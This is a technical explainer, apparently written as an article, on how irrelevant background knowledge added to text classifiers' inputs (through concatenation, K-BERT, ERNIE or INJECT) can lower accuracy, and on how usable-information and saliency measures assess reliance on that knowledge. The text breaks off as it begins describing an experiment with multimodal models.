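# How irrelevant background knowledge degrades text classifiers, and how saliency tests measure reliance on it

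## Text classifiers that are given background knowledge

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, sarcastic or sincere, or for or against a proposal. People make such judgements using knowledge that the text leaves out. For example, a reader needs some idea of how students feel about early exams to get a student's joke about one. Researchers have therefore tried to help classifiers by adding background material to the input, such as an extract from Wikipedia, facts from a knowledge graph or sentences written by another model. *Injected knowledge* means any text, facts or vectors that a classifier receives beyond the text it has to label.

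Adding background knowledge raises accuracy on some tasks, but on others accuracy stays the same or falls, even when the added sentences are true and on topic. It is not obvious how information irrelevant to the label can lower accuracy, or whether a given classifier used the information at all. To check whether it did, researchers run saliency tests, which score how much each part of an input influences the output.

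Most of the evidence concerns fine-tuned classifiers, which are fairly small networks that first learn general patterns of language and then train on labelled examples of one task. They remain in use even though large language models can label text from a written instruction. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned networks with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard sentiment and topic benchmarks. The fine-tuned networks were competitive and often more accurate, and their cost and delay were 10 to 100 times lower. Both language models are now old, so the accuracy result may no longer hold, but the speed advantage probably does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for a specialised model, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model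 that writes out its answer.

### From text to label

Many of these classifiers descend from the network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token then becomes an *embedding*, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT). The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two texts.

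Twelve layers then revise these vectors in turn. The part of a layer that matters most here is *attention*, through which each token's vector takes in information from the others. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed, every token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ is

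$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors; dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The function that turns scores into weights is the *softmax*. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one, so an added sentence always takes some share of the attention, though the share can be tiny.

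After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the classification token's vector. This *pooled vector* $h$ represents the whole input. The classifier multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, which has one row per label, to get one score per label, $z = Wh$. These scores are the *logits*, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. The loss on an example is $-\log p(y)$, where $y$ is the correct label, and fine-tuning adjusts all the weights in the network to reduce the average loss.

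With two labels it is enough to follow a single number, the *decision margin*:

$$m = \log p(\text{sarcastic}) - \log p(\text{sincere}) = z_{\text{sarcastic}} - z_{\text{sincere}}$$

The sign of $m$ gives the prediction. Suppose the margin is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability of sarcasm. If an added sentence lowers the margin by 0.5, to −0.1, the probability falls to 47.5% and the predicted label flips. If the margin had started at 4, the same decrease would have left the label, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged.

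### Where the knowledge comes from

One common source of background knowledge is ConceptNet, a graph that links words and phrases by labelled edges. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes its facts as coming from experts, crowdsourcing and games designed to collect them. Wikipedia supplies longer passages about the people and things a text mentions. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a language model of the same name that takes an event and generates commonsense guesses about what the person involved wants or what happens to them as a result. More recently, language models have been able to write a paragraph of background when prompted.

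The simplest way to give a classifier background knowledge is *concatenation*, which places the knowledge after the text with a separator token between them. The network then processes both as one sequence. Devlin and colleagues point out that attention over such a joined pair already lets the representation of each text depend on the other.

*Does Commonsense help in detecting Sarcasm?* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2021) applies COMET to sarcasm detection. One of its sarcastic examples is the message "final at 7am, I'm ready". COMET's output for this message, turned into sentences, was "The person wants to go to bed" and "The person has to go to work". These sentences make explicit the conflict between what the writer wants and what is coming, which is what makes the message sarcastic. An added sentence such as "Seven in the morning comes before noon" would be true and on the same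 topic as the message, but it would give no hint of whether the writer means what they wrote.

### When knowledge counts as useful

COMET generates its lines from the message alone, so they add no information about the label for someone who already has the message. If two people send the same words, one sarcastically and one in earnest, a fixed procedure attaches the same lines to both. If $Y$ is the label, $X$ the text and $K$ the knowledge, then $K$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, which in Shannon's information theory means $I(Y;K \mid X) = 0$. The same is true of a Wikipedia extract or a set of ConceptNet edges that a fixed rule selects using only the text. However, the sender's earlier messages, or an explanation by someone who had already seen the label, can carry information about the label that the text lacks.

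This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that no computation on a signal can increase the information in it. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove that an ideal classifier, one that has the true probability of each label for every text, never has a lower error rate on a processed input than on the original.

Shannon information is the wrong measure for real classifiers because they are far from ideal. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a replacement that accounts for the model's limits. They give the example of an encrypted message, which has exactly as much Shannon information about its topic as the plain one because unlimited computation could decode it. No ordinary classifier could extract that information from the encrypted text, so decrypting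 it creates *usable* information.

To make this exact, fix a class of models $\mathcal{V}$, for instance every setting of BERT's weights. The uncertainty that remains about the label, given the text, is the lowest average loss that any model in the class can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Injected knowledge comes on top of the text, so what matters is how much lower the loss can go once the model has both. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied this conditional version:

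$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(K \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, K)$$

Knowledge is *useful* for a class of models if this quantity is above zero and *irrelevant* if it is zero, even if the knowledge shares a topic with the text. Usefulness depends on the class. For example, COMET's inference about wanting to go to bed might help a small network that has learned little about exams, but be irrelevant to a larger one that does equally well using only the word "final".

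Estimating the quantity takes two rounds of fine-tuning, one on the text alone and one on text and knowledge together, followed by a comparison of losses on held-out examples. For a single example the comparison is

$$-\log_2 g[x](y) + \log_2 g'[x,k](y)$$

where $g$ is the model fine-tuned without the knowledge and $g'$ the one fine-tuned with it. This adapts the *pointwise* measure of Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, which compares a model that has the text with one that has no input at all. If $g$ gives the correct label 60% and $g'$ gives it 80%, the knowledge was worth about 0.42 bits on that example. If $g'$ gives it 50%, the value is −0.26 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) glosses a negative value as a case where the model would do better to ignore the input. Single values below zero are compatible with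 a positive average, so knowledge can be useful over a dataset and still hurt on particular sentences.

Estimates from finite data can be slightly above or below zero even when the input is useless. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested BERT on a task where the label indicates whether one sentence follows from another, but gave it only the first sentence. The average value was 0.032 bits for one of the three labels and −0.016 for the other two, which they interpreted as meaning that the first sentence alone was useless. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) sets a tolerance of 0.01 bits to allow for this variation.

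An addition can share a topic with the text, or even contain the right answer, without being useful. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) used a conditional measure of this kind to score written explanations of answers against a baseline sentence that only restated the question and answer. The measure gave lower scores to knowledge-base sentences that contained the correct answer without explaining it.

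### Why harm needs an explanation

By this definition, the usable information in $K$ cannot be negative if the class of models allows a model to disregard an input when it does better that way. Xu and colleagues call this property *optional ignorance*. A class with this property contains a model that receives both the text and the knowledge, disregards the knowledge, and gives the same predictions as the best text-only model. The best model with access to both must therefore do at least as well as the best text-only model. A simple network can disregard an input by setting the weights on it to zero. Attention weights cannot be exactly zero, but they can get arbitrarily close.

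Background knowledge should not make a classifier less accurate if the classifier trains with that knowledge present, has unlimited training data, and can ignore the knowledge. If accuracy does fall, at least one of these conditions was not met.

**The model never learned to ignore the addition.** A classifier trained on plain messages has never had to learn what to do with a sentence about noon. The theory offers no guarantee here, because it compares models that have each trained on the kind of input they receive. The clearest numbers come from next-word prediction, not from fine-tuned classifiers. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed when various sentences were put in front of "The capital of Germany is". A sentence that gave the answer raised it by 4.8, and a false one that named Munich lowered it by 2.6. An irrelevant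 sentence about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3, nearly as much as the false one. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. These figures are for one illustrative question, but they show that an addition containing no evidence can change the output a lot. Even when the knowledge was there throughout training, a milder form of the same problem can remain if training stops short of the best available model.

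**The training data are finite.** With few examples, irrelevant inputs line up with the labels by chance, and the classifier picks up the coincidence. Turgeman and Tirer worked this out for a much simpler classifier than BERT. Their inputs are points in $d$ dimensions, in two clusters, and the classifier assigns a new point to the nearer of the two cluster averages it has estimated from $N$ examples of each. With $S$ for how well separated the clusters are, the error rate is approximately

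$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Irrelevant knowledge corresponds to extra dimensions that raise $d$ and leave $S$ alone. Put in $S = 1$ and 50 examples per class, and going from 100 dimensions to 200 raises the error from 24.1% to 28.3%. With 5,000 examples per class the same step costs a tenth of a point, from 16.0% to 16.1%, and in the limit both reach 15.9%. The formula also explains how knowledge computed from the text can help in practice, whatever the data processing inequality implies for an ideal classifier. Processing that strips out noise and keeps the signal lowers $d$, and Turgeman and Tirer prove that with balanced classes this reduces their approximate error at every finite sample size. How far a formula about Gaussian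 clusters carries over to a fine-tuned transformer is another matter; the direction of the effect seems safer than its size.

**Adding knowledge to the input can make the text itself harder to use.** Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a network whose first layer mixes two inputs using fixed random weights. Later layers never receive the text on its own, so training cannot find a setting that ignores the knowledge, and optional ignorance fails. Input length can also cause problems. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that joining inputs leaves the class of models unchanged only while the result stays under the network's token limit. Past that limit, some of the input must be cut, and if the cut falls on the message, the classifier loses evidence to make room for background.

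### Usefulness, reliance and accuracy

*Reliance* is how much a classifier's output depends on the injected knowledge, whether that knowledge helps or harms. It is a property of one trained model, whereas usefulness concerns the best that a whole class of models could do. Papers often treat the two as the same. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies text generators that draw on retrieved passages, computes the divergence between the model's predictions with and without a passage and treats the result as a signal of the passage's usefulness. But divergence is never negative, so a passage that changes the model's answer from right to wrong can score as high as one that does the reverse. The divergence measures reliance, and it measures information about the true answer only if the model's probabilities are correct.

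*SePer* (2025) comes closer, since it counts only the shift in a model's belief towards the correct answer and lets a passage's value depend on the model that receives it. It also requires an irrelevant passage to have zero value. That is a reasonable requirement for the passage, but irrelevant passages do seem to shift models' beliefs, judging by the effect of the sentence about computers on "Berlin". A shift of zero in one model also doesn't show whether the knowledge was irrelevant or the model had failed to learn to use it.

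Accuracy also differs from usable information, since it depends only on which label is most probable and not on the probabilities themselves. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained their models for too long, usable information fell to its lowest point while test accuracy had barely dropped, because the probabilities of the correct labels fell well before the models started predicting wrong ones.

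A classifier's accuracy can stay the same even when background knowledge affects its predictions. Suppose that adding the knowledge changes the predicted label on 100 of 1,000 test sentences. The share of labels that change, here 10%, is the *flip rate*. If 50 of the changes correct a mistake and 50 introduce one, accuracy does not change.

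## Where the knowledge enters the classifier and what it can disturb

The effect background knowledge can have on a prediction depends partly on where it enters the network. Researchers have put it after the text, inside the text, into the vectors of particular words, and into a second network whose output the first one uses. These designs differ in which text tokens the knowledge can directly affect, and in how many layers.

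### Concatenation

When the knowledge follows the text, every text token and the classification token can attend to every knowledge token in all twelve of BERT's layers. Any attention given to the knowledge reduces the share left for the text. If a 20-token message comes with 60 tokens of background and a token scores all 80 equally, three quarters of its attention goes to the background. A trained network won't score them equally, but it has to learn to give low scores to every kind of irrelevant sentence it may encounter.

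Beck, Waldis and Gurevych (2022), in *Robust Integration of Contextual Information for Cross-Target Stance Detection*, list this direct influence on attention as one of two drawbacks of concatenation. The other is the length limit. BERT accepts 512 tokens, or about one page according to *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026). Two of them are special tokens (*Beyond Token Limits*, 2025), and the separator between text and knowledge is a third, which leaves 509. A 400-token article and a 300-token Wikipedia extract together exceed that by 191 tokens. Cutting the excess from the end removes only background if the background comes last, but nearly half the article if the background comes first.

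Newer encoders have made truncation rarer. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, a replacement for BERT that accepts 8,192 tokens. This limit prevents most truncation, but irrelevant text still competes for attention, and the input can hold much more of it.

### K-BERT's sentence tree

In *K-BERT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the knowledge in the input while limiting which words could attend to it. They wanted to prevent *knowledge noise*, in which too much added knowledge can divert a sentence from its correct meaning. Knowledge noise is narrower than irrelevance to the label, since a fact can leave a sentence's meaning intact and still be useless for classifying it.

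K-BERT draws on a knowledge graph made of triples, such as (Cook, CEO, Apple). A program finds the entity names in the sentence, looks up their triples and attaches each triple to its entity as a branch, forming a *sentence tree*. K-BERT then flattens the tree because a transformer needs a single sequence. In the paper's example, a sentence about Tim Cook visiting Beijing becomes "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now".

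The flattened sentence is unreadable, and K-BERT repairs it in two ways. First, it gives the words *soft positions*. With the classification token at 0, "is" keeps position 3, right after "Cook", although two inserted words now stand between them. But "CEO" also comes right after "Cook" on its own branch, so it has position 3 as well, and the network could take the two words for neighbours. The second repair, the *visible matrix*, prevents this by specifying which pairs of tokens can read each other:

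$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if tokens } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same branch} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The original sentence counts as a branch too, so "Cook" belongs both to the sentence and to the branch about Apple. K-BERT adds the matrix to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$S = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top + M}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h' = SV$$

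Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the query, key and value vectors of all the tokens, and $h'$ holds the updated token vectors. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a hidden token gets a weight of exactly zero, which ordinary attention can only approach. However, the rule is fixed by which entity a fact is about, so the network can't relax or tighten it depending on how useful the fact is.

In the example, "China" describes Beijing, not Apple, so the matrix hides "China" and "Apple" from each other. It also hides "Apple" from the classification token. The flattened input has 13 tokens, counting "is a" as one, and six of them are knowledge. If the classification token scored every token it could see equally, it would give 46% of its attention to knowledge without the matrix and none with it.

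Content from "Apple" still reaches the classification token, one layer after it reaches "Cook", because "Cook" can attend to "Apple" and the classification token can attend to "Cook". Liu and colleagues intended "Apple" to enrich the representation of "Cook" without acting on the rest of the sentence directly. But content from "Apple" can also reach "China" in three layers, by way of "Cook" and "Beijing". The added knowledge changes only the entity names' vectors in the first layer, but it can change the vector of every word in the sentence from the second layer on. The matrix therefore limits how an irrelevant fact can affect the prediction, but doesn't prevent it from doing so over twelve layers.

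Inserting facts in the middle of the text also makes truncation worse than appending them would. Each inserted word pushes the words after it closer to the length limit, so truncation removes the writer's own words from the end and keeps the facts attached to earlier names.

Liu and colleagues tested K-BERT on twelve Chinese tasks, adding knowledge during fine-tuning and prediction but not during pre-training. It had no significant effect on four sentiment tasks, which they attributed to emotional words being enough to judge sentiment. It helped most where the task was about specialised names. In finding medical terms in patient records, a medical graph raised F1 from 92.5 to 94.2. (F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the model's finds are right with how many of the true cases it finds.)

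The evidence for knowledge noise comes from a test of choosing the best answer to legal questions, where K-BERT scored below plain BERT with the visible matrix off. But soft positions only work together with the matrix. If the matrix is off and soft positions stay on, "is" and "CEO" share a position and nothing separates them, so some of the loss may come from scrambled word order rather than the knowledge. Later systems refined the matrix, but *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) still warned that inserting triples may damage the structure of the sentence.

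### Removing knowledge by type

Bhana and van Zyl (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, adapted K-BERT to English and tried to find out which kinds of facts degraded the classifier. They took other names for an entity, categories it belongs to, and short descriptions from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The program inserted a fact only if its similarity to the sentence, measured with a language model, passed a threshold. They trained every version with ten random seeds, which set the random choices made in training.

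One task was STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. BERT's ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 85.73 out of 100, and K-BERT's had 85.66. Leaving out one or two kinds of facts gave correlations between 85.64 and 85.80, and using hand-picked facts gave 85.65. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.5, seven times the gap between BERT and K-BERT, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Bhana and van Zyl concluded that all the kinds of knowledge introduced noise, but the results are equally consistent with the facts having no effect on this task.

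The second task was sorting news articles from the AG News collection into four categories, and here the scores didn't fall. BERT got 94.60% right and K-BERT 94.65%, again not a significant difference. Hand-picked facts raised accuracy to 95.24%, well outside the spread across seeds. For example, an article that mentioned Manchester United would get the words "football club" if it didn't already contain them. It's hard to say how much of the gain came from Wikidata, because the people choosing the facts had read each article and were trying to add only what would help with the task. Their choices could pass on their own judgement that an article was about sport.

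Bhana and van Zyl could also test truncation on AG News, because they had limited its articles to 128 tokens. When they added facts only where there was room without cutting the article, K-BERT's accuracy went from 94.65% to 94.69%. Truncation therefore had very little effect on accuracy here, probably because the opening of a news article usually indicates its category. It could reduce accuracy much more on short messages whose last words reverse their meaning.

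### ERNIE's entity vectors

A knowledge graph can also supply vectors instead of words. *ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) used vectors of 100 numbers for about five million Wikidata entities. These came from TransE, which places entities so that adding a relation's vector to an entity's vector gives a point near the related entity. The program TAGME finds the names in a text and links each to its Wikidata entry, and ERNIE attaches the entity's vector to the first token of the name.

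The first six layers of ERNIE are ordinary BERT layers that read only the text. In each of the next six, text tokens attend to one another and entities attend to one another, and then a fusion step joins each token $j$ that has an entity $k$ to that entity:

$$h_j = \sigma(W_t\, w_j + W_e\, e_k + b)$$

In this formula $w_j$ is the token's vector, $e_k$ is the entity's vector, $W_t$ and $W_e$ are learned matrices, $b$ is a learned constant vector and $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function. Further matrices turn $h_j$ into a new token vector and a new entity vector for the next layer. A token without an entity goes through the same step without the $W_e\, e_k$ term. Only the first token of a name therefore receives the knowledge directly, and the other words get it from that token through attention in later layers.

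The entity vectors enter by addition, so they take up no room in the text sequence and can't cause truncation or draw attention away from the text. But $W_e$ is the same for every sentence, so the network has little means of giving an entity more weight in one sentence than in another. If TAGME links the apple in a recipe to the company, the company's vector is added to the word's. Zhang and colleagues anticipated bad links and put some random ones into pre-training so that the network would learn to cope with them. Liu and colleagues also objected that the text and entity vectors are trained separately, so the two sets of numbers don't naturally correspond, and that ERNIE ignores the relations between entities.

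ERNIE did best on tasks about entities. On FewRel, where the model has to name the relation between two entities in a sentence, F1 rose from 84.9 for BERT to 88.3 for ERNIE. The sentences in FewRel express facts from Wikidata, so Zhang and colleagues first removed those facts from the graph to keep it from supplying the answers. F1 was 85.8 without entity vectors at fine-tuning, and 85.6 with the vectors but without the pre-training task that trained ERNIE to match tokens to entities. Most of the gain required both the vectors and that task.

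On general language tasks, ERNIE performed about as well as BERT when there was plenty of training data. On smaller datasets, it scored 2.4 points higher than BERT on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 2.6 points lower on STS-B. Zhang and colleagues described the small-data results as unstable, and with only one leaderboard score per model, we can't tell whether the added knowledge did harm or the lower score was due to chance.

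### INJECT and a second encoder

The fourth design uses a separate encoder for the knowledge. Beck and colleagues built one for *stance detection*, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against a given target. In one of their examples, a comment says only that school uniforms create a sense of school spirit, and the added knowledge defines school spirit as the enthusiasm and pride students feel.

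Their system, INJECT, consists of two copies of BERT. One encodes the text and its target and the other encodes the knowledge. They exchange information in a single layer through *cross-attention*, in which one sequence supplies the queries and the other supplies the keys and values. Write $T$ for the text vectors and $C$ for the knowledge vectors in that layer, after each encoder has applied its own self-attention. The exchange takes two steps:

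$$C' = \text{Attention}(Q = C,\; K = T,\; V = T)$$
$$T' = \text{Attention}(Q = T,\; K = C',\; V = C')$$

In the first step, the knowledge tokens attend to the text, and in the second, the text tokens attend to the updated knowledge. Each step also includes the other usual operations of a transformer layer. If there are several knowledge sentences, INJECT averages the results. The classifier then makes its prediction from the updated text tokens alone.

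Beck and colleagues tried the exchange at layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, and used layer 12 throughout because it did best on development data. The model therefore processes the text without the knowledge for eleven layers and combines the two only in the last. The knowledge has its own length limit, so it doesn't take space from the text. INJECT also needs less computation than concatenation, but twice as many parameters. For 100 tokens of text and 100 of knowledge, concatenation compares 40,000 pairs of tokens in every layer, while INJECT compares 20,000 in every layer and another 20,000 in the layer with the exchange.

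Part of what the text receives in the second step also comes from the text itself. The values in the first step are text vectors, so each knowledge token returns a mixture of them, and the knowledge mainly affects their proportions. This may help explain why irrelevant knowledge did so little harm in the experiments.

Beck and colleagues tested INJECT on 16 English stance datasets, which included tweets, news articles and debate posts. The targets in each test set never appeared in its training set. They trained every model with ten seeds and scored it by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The knowledge came from ConceptNet, from CauseNet (causal claims gathered from the web) and from T0pp, a language model that they prompted either to define phrases or to explain how two phrases were related. They used random text as a control.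 The average scores, with the reported spread, were as follows.

| Knowledge | Concatenated | Cross-attention (INJECT) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.5 ± 1.1 | 57.3 ± 1.0 |
| ConceptNet | 55.7 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 1.0 |
| CauseNet | 54.9 ± 1.3 | 57.7 ± 0.9 |
| T0pp, definitions | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.5 ± 1.0 |
| T0pp, relations | 56.2 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 1.0 |
| All sources together | 55.5 ± 1.3 | 57.2 ± 0.9 |

BERT scored 56.8 ± 0.8 when given the text and target but no knowledge. Concatenating any kind of knowledge lowered that average, but every kind of knowledge, including random text, raised it when added through cross-attention.

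INJECT's best result is 1.0 point above BERT, but random text alone gives a gain of 0.5. So about half the gain must come from the architecture (the second encoder, the extra parameters, or the way the exchange changes training) rather than the content of the knowledge. Random text lets us roughly separate the two effects. The score with random text minus the score with no knowledge measures the effect of the architecture, and the score with real knowledge minus the score with random text measures the effect of the content. These are +0.5 and +0.5 for cross-attention, and −2.3 and +1.7 for concatenation. Real knowledge was therefore better than random text in both designs, and by a wider margin with concatenation, but there it didn't make up for the loss from adding text to the input.

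The split of INJECT's gain is uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten seeds, the standard error of a difference between two of these averages is about 0.4. The loss from concatenating random text is more than five times that, and INJECT's full gain is about two and a half times. Each half of the gain is little more than one standard error, so it isn't clear that the content contributed anything. The 57.8 is also the best of five results with real knowledge. Those five average 57.5, only 0.2 above random text, and ConceptNet scored slightly below random text.

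Most of the average gain comes from one dataset of tweets about rumours, where the score rose from 40.5 to 52.2 with T0pp's relations. BERT's own scores on that dataset had a standard deviation of 9.8 across seeds. On the other 15 datasets, the average gain was about 0.45 points with T0pp's relations and 0.3 with random text. On two of them (claims on debate topics and user posts on thousands of topics), INJECT's improvement was statistically significant, but random text gave exactly the same scores as the relations.

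Beck and colleagues explain the effect of random text as regularisation, meaning that the design makes the network less likely to learn accidental patterns. They measured how closely the model's internal weighting of tokens followed the words most typical of a given target and label. INJECT raised this correlation on three of six datasets and lowered it on the other three. They interpret the increases as attention to relevant words and some of the decreases as fewer spurious correlations. This explanation is hard to test because it fits a change in either direction. A better check would be to run INJECT with an empty second input, or with the text itself in both encoders.

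Adding knowledge also improved results on average with two stronger encoders, by 0.3 points for RoBERTa and 1.1 for ELECTRA, though these tests used three seeds and no random control. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa without any knowledge improved results by 4.8 points.

In an appendix, Beck and colleagues compared the two designs on knowledge that was certain to help. For e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they used human-written explanations of the correct answers. For Snopes, a fact-checking dataset, they used the evidence supplied with each claim. The random text was sentences from old books. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over three seeds.

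| | e-SNLI, ideal | e-SNLI, random | Snopes, ideal | Snopes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 90.33 | 90.33 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Concatenated | 98.70 | 90.08 | 78.0 | 49.7 |
| Cross-attention | 98.35 | 90.52 | 75.8 | 51.1 |

On Snopes, cross-attention lost 0.7 points with random text, compared with 2.1 for concatenation, but it also gained 2.2 points less from good evidence. The e-SNLI differences are much smaller but in the same direction. INJECT seems to make the classifier rely less on its knowledge in general, which helps when the knowledge is poor and hurts slightly when it is good. A designer has to guess whether poor or good knowledge is more likely.

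### What has replaced these systems

All four designs date from when BERT was the standard starting point, and large language models have since overtaken them in stance detection. The clearest recent evidence comes from *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition where 30 teams classified Arabic tweets about targets absent from the training data. The organisers scored systems by the average F1 for the labels "favor" and "against". On electric cars and a school-term reform, the organisers' best fine-tuned encoder scored 72.2, and a language model given a plain instruction scored 74.8. The winning team scored 94.0 by combining fine-tuned language models with another language model that was shown similar labelled examples. The team used a fine-tuned BERT-type encoder only to find those examples.

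Teams still used concatenation after this change. The fourth-placed team, which scored 91.8, wrote a short factual description of each target and put it in front of every tweet, and the runner-up gave its model similar "target cards". The scores don't isolate the effect of the descriptions, because the teams changed several things at once. The fourth-placed system, for instance, also adjusted its answers to match the published number of tweets with each label. Background may help here, because Albalawi and colleagues found that systems given only the target and the tweet struggled when a tweet never named its target, as when someone opposed electric cars by complaining about the power grid. They present this as a plausible reading of the errors, not a controlled result.

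*Retrieval from Within* (2026) reports that, outside classification, retrieving passages and adding them to a language model's prompt has become the default when a question needs outside information. The paper adds that putting everything into one long prompt takes a lot of computation, and that models remain unreliable when the relevant evidence is thinly spread. Cross-attention like INJECT's is harder to transfer to current language models. *UNREAL* (2026) notes that a retrieval method built on cross-attention can't be applied directly to decoder-only models, now the dominant type, because they have no separate encoder to read from.

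Some of the older ideas have reappeared in forms that suit these models. *KBLaM* (2024) turns each triple into a single knowledge token. The prompt's tokens can attend to all the knowledge tokens, but the knowledge tokens can't attend to one another, much as K-BERT hides "Apple" from "China". *SR-KI* (2025) builds on the same method. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model encodes each retrieved document separately and only the last block of the prompt attends to them all. This is mainly to save computation by reusing the encoded documents. *ReFilter* (2026) is closer to ERNIE because it converts retrieved passages into vectors that fit a language model's internal representation, but it adds a gate to filter them.

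*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mask, in a small classifier fine-tuned from a modern encoder to answer several questions about one document in a single pass. Each question can attend to the document but not to the other questions, and the questions share positions as K-BERT's branches do. The document attends only to itself, so adding a question cannot change the document's vectors, even indirectly. Asking a question with others instead of alone changed the outputs by less than 0.00001 with the mask, which is rounding error, and by 14.3 without it. The mask separates questions and answer options, and nobody has yet shown that the same arrangement would work for background knowledge. It would protect the text completely, but the classifier would then have to combine text and knowledge after encoding the text, as INJECT does in its last layer.

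## How irrelevant text shifts a prediction inside a transformer

Concatenation makes every added token compete with the text for attention. The softmax formula shows what this competition could do to the decision margin.

### Attention dilution

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations side by side, called *heads*, each with its own weights. Take one head and one token that reads from the others, such as BERT's classification token. Let $s_i$ be the score it gives to token $i$ before the softmax, and sum the exponentials separately over the text $T$ and the knowledge $K$:

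$$Z_T = \sum_{i \in T} \exp(s_i), \qquad Z_K = \sum_{j \in K} \exp(s_j)$$

With the text alone, the head's output is $o_T = \sum_{i \in T} \exp(s_i)\,v_i / Z_T$. Adding the knowledge changes the denominator of every weight to $Z_T + Z_K$, and the output becomes

$$o = \lambda\, o_T + (1-\lambda)\, o_K, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_T}{Z_T + Z_K}$$

where $o_K$ is the output the head would give from the knowledge alone. The share of attention left to the text is $\lambda$, and *attention dilution* is the resulting loss in the text's contribution. Its size depends on the scores as well as the number of tokens. For the earlier case of a 20-token message and 60 equally scored knowledge tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.25. If the head scores each knowledge token 3 points lower, each counts for only 5% of a text token and $\lambda$ rises to 0.87. With 240 such tokens it falls to 0.63.

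Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, extended this argument from a head's output to the decision margin. If the rest of the network turns the output into a margin by a linear function, the margin is a mixture in the same proportions:

$$m_1 \approx \lambda\, m_0 + (1-\lambda)\, m_K = a\,m_0 + b$$

$m_0$ is the margin without the added text, $m_1$ is the margin with it, and $m_K$ is the margin that the added text would produce by itself. The slope $a$ is the share left to the original input, and the intercept $b$ is how far the added text shifts the margin towards one label. Dilution alone multiplies the margin by a positive number, which keeps its sign, so it never changes the label. But it also brings the margin closer to zero, where a small shift towards the other label is enough to change the prediction.

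The formula for $o$ is exact only if the text's own scores and value vectors don't change. That holds in the first layer but not in later ones, where the text tokens have already attended to the knowledge. The rest of the network isn't linear, though it may be nearly linear over a small range. The derivation also uses one head to represent all the heads and layers, and a single line can fit a whole dataset only if $\lambda$ and $m_K$ are similar for every example. Transformer layers add the attention output to the token's existing vector, which dilution doesn't change, so the slope could be much closer to 1 than $\lambda$ is. Wang and colleagues present the argument as a reason to expect a straight line, not as a full causal explanation.

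### A straight line in multimodal models

The experiment used four multimodal models, which take an image and text as input. The models answered yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether an object was present. Each question appeared once alone and once followed by an unrelated sentence of 13 to 30 words from Wikipedia, introduced as a caption "possibly related to the image". The margin was the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

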